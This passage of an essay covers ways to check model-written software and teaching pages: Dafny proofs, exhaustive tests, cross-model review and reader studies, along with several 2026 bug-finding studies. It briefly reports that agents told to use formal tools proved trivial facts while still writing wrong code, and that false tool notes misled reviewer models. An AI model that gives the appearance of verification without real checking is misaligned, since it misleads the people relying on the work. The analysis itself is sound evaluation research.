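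Such averages may be good enough for perception, because people judge length fairly consistently and a modest claim such as "the larger value looks larger" leaves a wide margin for error. For comprehension, experiments so far have found average gains of a few points, which do not bound how often a given reader will misunderstand. Even a perfect model of the reader would not settle whether a selection of data is fair. It could predict what people will conclude from the months since April, but somebody would still have to decide whether April was a fair place to start.

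## How can proof, tests and review be combined?

Suppose somebody asks a model for a web page that teaches binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle item and discarding the half that can't contain the number. No single method can check everything on the page, which has a short JavaScript function, a few paragraphs of text, and an animation that searches a list of seven numbers.

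| Claim | Method | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns the right index | Proof, then generated tests of the JavaScript | Whether the specification matches what the text promises |
| The search always stops | Proof | Whether the JavaScript matches the proved version |
| A list of 1,000 items takes at most 10 steps | Proof | Whether readers count steps the same way |
| The frames match the run | Comparison with a recorded run | What viewers make of the movement between frames |
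| The layout holds on a phone | Measurements in real browsers | Browsers and fonts that nobody tried |
| The other statements in the text are true | Review by another model | Mistakes that both models make |
| A beginner understands the page | A study with readers | Readers unlike those in the study |

### The search function

In Dafny, the search and its specification could look like this:

```
method Search(a: seq<int>, k: int) returns (r: int)
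  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |a| ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures r == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] != k
  ensures r != -1 ==> 0 <= r < |a| && a[r] == k
{
  var lo, hi := 0, |a|;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < k
    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < |a| ==> a[i] > k
  {
    var mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
    if a[mid] < k { lo := mid + 1; }
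    else if a[mid] > k { hi := mid; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The precondition is that the list is sorted. If the result is −1, k is not in the list, and any other result is a position that holds k.

The loop invariant is that every number before position lo is smaller than k, and every number from position hi onwards is larger. Both ranges are empty at the start, so the invariant holds. Because the list is sorted, if the middle number is smaller than k, so is everything before it, and lo can move past the middle. The same reasoning applies to hi. When lo and hi meet, the two ranges cover the whole list, so k isn't in it.

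The search stops because `hi − lo` is a whole number that gets smaller on every pass through the loop and can't go below zero. If the model had written `lo := mid` instead of `lo := mid + 1`, a search for 7 in the list `[5]` would run forever, and Dafny would reject the function.

For the number of steps, let n be the length of the list and s the number of completed turns. Each turn at least halves the range that remains, so

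(hi − lo) × 2<sup>s</sup> ≤ n

Another turn starts only if hi − lo is at least 1, which requires 2<sup>s</sup> ≤ n. The search therefore takes at most ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 turns, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 items that is 10, the number given on the page. But a model could easily write "at most log₂ n steps", which is false because a list of 8 items can take 4 steps, and log₂ 8 is 3.

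The proof can succeed even if the text describes the result incorrectly. If the text promises the first occurrence of k, this specification is too loose because it accepts any position that holds k. The example from Agarwal and colleagues has the same loose postcondition. Testing whether the specification rejects a later occurrence of k would reveal the problem before anyone starts on the proof. Sergey (2026) reports that tests on generated inputs were better than symbolic methods at finding faults in Lean specifications written by models.

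### From the proof to the page

The page shows JavaScript that a model translated from Dafny, and the translation can introduce mistakes. In Dafny, 5 / 2 is 2, but in JavaScript it is 2.5. If the translation omits the rounding, a search of a five-item list looks up item 2.5, which doesn't exist. JavaScript treats the missing value as neither smaller nor larger than k, so the function returns 2.5.

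Tests catch this immediately, and they can be unusually thorough for this function because it only compares items with k. For a list of n different numbers, k either equals one of them or falls into one of the n + 1 gaps around them, which makes 2n + 1 cases. Covering all lengths from 0 to 1,000 takes 1,001², or 1,002,001, searches. A laptop can run them all in seconds and compare each result with a simple search that looks at every item. Random lists with repeated numbers can cover the rest.

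These tests would miss a fault that appears only in very large lists. Many programmers calculate the middle as (lo + hi) / 2. With 32-bit integers, that sum can overflow when the list has more than 2<sup>30</sup> items, about 1.07 billion. A Dafny proof would miss the fault too, because Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, but Verus would catch it.

For the animation, a tool can add instructions to the JavaScript function that record lo, hi and mid on every turn. Suppose the list is 3, 7, 11, 15, 20, 26, 31 and the reader searches for 20:

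| Turn | lo | hi | mid | Number at mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

Each frame should highlight the positions from lo up to but not including hi. Some versions of binary search include hi in the range, and a model might draw the animation for one of those. The last frame would then highlight both 20 and 26, although the code has just ruled out 26. A list of seven numbers allows only 15 different searches, so a program can compare every frame with the recorded run. For this list, that check is as conclusive as a proof. If readers can enter their own lists, the program has to test a sample of generated lists.

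The layout depends on simple arithmetic and a lot of browser behaviour. Seven 48-pixel boxes with 8-pixel gaps need 7 × 48 + 6 × 8 = 384 pixels, so they don't fit on a phone screen 360 pixels wide. VizAssert can't handle pages with JavaScript, so the practical check is to open the page in several browsers at every width from 320 to 430 pixels and measure whether anything extends past the edge of the screen.

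### What to ask reviewers and readers

The text might also say that binary search is always faster than checking the items one by one. This is false, because checking one by one finds the 3 at the start of the list immediately, while binary search takes three steps. Somebody could formalise the sentence and refute it, but having a model from another family review the text is quicker.

The reviewer may be less careful if it is told that part of the page has a proof. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, with notes from an analysis tool, some of them deliberately false. Notes that falsely reported a safety check lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Having a model verify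 each note separately, and then showing the reviewer the notes that failed, recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not significant.

The safest arrangement is probably to give the reviewer one sentence at a time, along with the exact theorem instead of the word "verified". The person who ran the attack on lean-zip took a similar precaution by removing the theorems before Claude started testing.

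The claim about beginners has to be tested with beginners. Useful test questions require readers to apply the idea, for example by identifying which item the search checks next or what could go wrong in an unsorted list. If 18 of 20 beginners answer correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar beginners who would do so runs from 68 to 99 percent. That range is wide, but a model's opinion that the page is clear provides no such range. A comparison group that hasn't read the page would show how many could have answered without it.

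### Where cheaper methods do better

Binary search has an obvious specification, but the rules for larger programs are often unwritten, and code can break them without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a model to find such logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and tests whether suspected bugs are real. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to prove in words that the program is correct, and each step that fails points to a possible bug. The other two methods were fuzzing with a model's help and symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknown values as inputs and uses a solver to find which inputs reach each part of the code.

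Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code for 21 known bugs, nine in the database SQLite and the rest in three image or compression libraries. A bug counted as found if one of the model's inputs produced different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions. Each method got three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. In the blind trials the model had to infer the rule the code should obey, and in the informed trials the researchers supplied it.

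| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

None of the four methods produces a machine-checked proof, so these results don't count against formal verification. The most useful result is that knowing the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs found by code review and more than doubled the number found by informal proofs. Writing a specification can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody proves that the code meets it.

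The test is small and doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so the scores don't show how many false alarms a developer would have to sort through. Antipov (2026) adds in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. That may explain part of their progress in blind code review, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

The methods also revealed new bugs in software that other programs rely on for their safety. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. Necula and Lee proposed proof-carrying code for the same job. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line Rust program that reads freed memory, although Rust is supposed to reject such programs. The verifier and the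 compiler can both be part of a trusted base, and review is a low-effort way to look for faults in them.

Tests can find bugs in a prover. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, tested Alive2, which checks whether a compiler has changed what a function does. They generated a random function, altered it slightly, ran both versions to confirm that they behaved differently, and then had Alive2 compare them. If Alive2 accepts such a pair, it has a bug.

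Fuzzing did badly in Anthropic's comparison because it needs a way to recognise a wrong result. It does much better where bugs cause crashes or where a correct answer is available for comparison. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses on Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months the model-based tool found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25 percent. The overlap was nearer 60 percent in separate experiments, but in both cases each tool found bugs that the other missed. For algorithms, matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, recommends comparing results with a correct answer, and the page's tests do this using the simple search.

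### Tests and proofs that check too little

Property-based testing needs only a general rule, such as decode(encode(x)) = x, and generates inputs to look for a counterexample. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that infers such rules from a program's code and documentation, writes the tests, and examines any failures before reporting a bug. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages.

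The agent produced 984 reports for about $5,500. The researchers checked 50 of them and judged 56 percent to be valid bugs and 32 percent worth reporting, or about $10 per valid bug and $17 per bug worth reporting. The 50 came from the best-scoring 80 percent, so the full set is probably somewhat worse. One bug made a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, return negative numbers from a distribution that has none. The maintainers have merged a fix.

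Some rules were wrong. The agent expected every date of Easter to be a Sunday, but one package returned other weekdays for the Julian calendar, and its maintainers said this was intended. Rules can also be too weak. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues give an example test for a sorting function that checks only whether the output is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would also pass.

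The price per bug also leaves out the maintainers' time. Keles (2026) filed more than 500 reports in a month and wondered, in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, how important these bugs could be if billions of users had never hit them.

Formal tools have the same weakness if an agent chooses what to prove. In a comparison from September 2026, the programmer Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Zstd compression library under 26 different instructions, such as "Use Lean 4" or "Use property-based testing". Agents without any testing instructions did better than average, and the formal tools gave no clear advantage. With Verus, the agents often proved that if three numbers were within a range, then those three numbers were within that range. With SMT solvers, many proved facts related to one calculation and still got the calculation wrong:

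- Correct: byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
- Written: byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00

The symbol | combines binary digits instead of adding the numbers. If byte1 is 0 and byte2 is 1, the correct result is 32,768, but the agents' version gives 32,512.

Luu warns against reading much into the ranking, which covers one task and depends partly on chance. But the agents tended to prove things that were never in doubt, which is a good reason to choose the theorem before an agent starts on the proof. Experts did direct the work in an audit that Dahlgren (2026) describes in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*. A security firm was auditing Miden, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Before reviewing the code, the firm had agents spend six months building analysis tools and a Lean model. The work produced 95 machine-checked proofs, and the tools revealed that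 a check was missing, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds.

### When a proof is worth its price

Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, found that people usually blamed the expense or pointed out that a website isn't an aeroplane, and considered both explanations only partly true. A rough calculation can take both into account. A proof pays for itself if

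Δp × L > C + m × u

Here Δp is how much the proof lowers the probability of a serious failure, and L is the cost of such a failure. C is the cost of the first proof, including the time people spend reading the specification. The code changes m times during its life, and each repair of the proof costs u.

Suppose the first proof costs $5,000, each repair costs $500, and the code changes 40 times, for a total of $25,000. If the proof removes a 1 percent chance of failure, it is worth the money only if a failure would cost more than $2.5 million. The decision depends on these numbers, though nobody knows them precisely. Models have made proofs much cheaper to write, so repairs and reading now make up a larger share of the cost.

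Stable requirements reduce the work of writing and reviewing specifications. The correct result of a binary search doesn't change, and its specification takes three lines. Tax rules change often, and someone has to review another long specification each time.

A specification is still useful after a code change breaks its proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model can serve as a reference for fuzzing and for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A team can therefore test the new code against the old specification and decide later whether to repair the proof.

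Other methods need upkeep too. A program can repeat the layout measurements after every edit, but a rewritten explanation has to be tested on new readers, because the previous ones have already learned about binary search. For this page, the reader study may well take more work to maintain than the proof.

For a teaching page, the million tests are probably enough. A wrong index would embarrass the author and confuse some students, and the tests would catch almost any fault that could cause one. The invariant is still worth writing down because it helps a beginner understand why the search works. If the same function is part of a database that millions of people use, a proof is easy to justify, because a failure would do far more harm and the specification is just as short.

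### When nobody can say what the software should do

Many organisations have never written down what their software is supposed to do. A company's payroll program, with its mistakes, may be the only complete record of its payroll rules. Hacker News commenter adverbly argues that in practical engineering people are far from knowing the right questions to ask, so being able to verify the answers wouldn't change much.

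But a specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from those specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Memory safety is universal, so developers can require it without first specifying what a particular program should do. Claude's no-crash theorems relied on the same idea. Tweag (2026) notes that fully automatic methods can prove certain properties of certain programs without anyone writing a proof.

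Types are partial specifications too. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of multiplying two matrices, which makes sense only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. Some languages let programmers include this condition in the function's type, and the compiler then rejects any program that breaks it.

Even rules specific to one program can be easy to agree on. If the company can't decide where invoices without a due date belong in a sorted list, it can still require the output to contain exactly the same invoices as the input. This rule catches the function that silently drops undated invoices.

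The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A payroll program can be free of memory errors and still use the wrong tax rate. Models can help find the missing rules, since in Anthropic's blind trials they found about half of the bugs without being told which rules the code broke. But a model can't determine whether an odd result is a mistake or a decision somebody made years ago. As with the dates of Easter, the answer has to come from the people responsible for the software, and they may find a specific question from the model, such as "Should undated invoices go last?", much easier to answer than a request for a complete specification.
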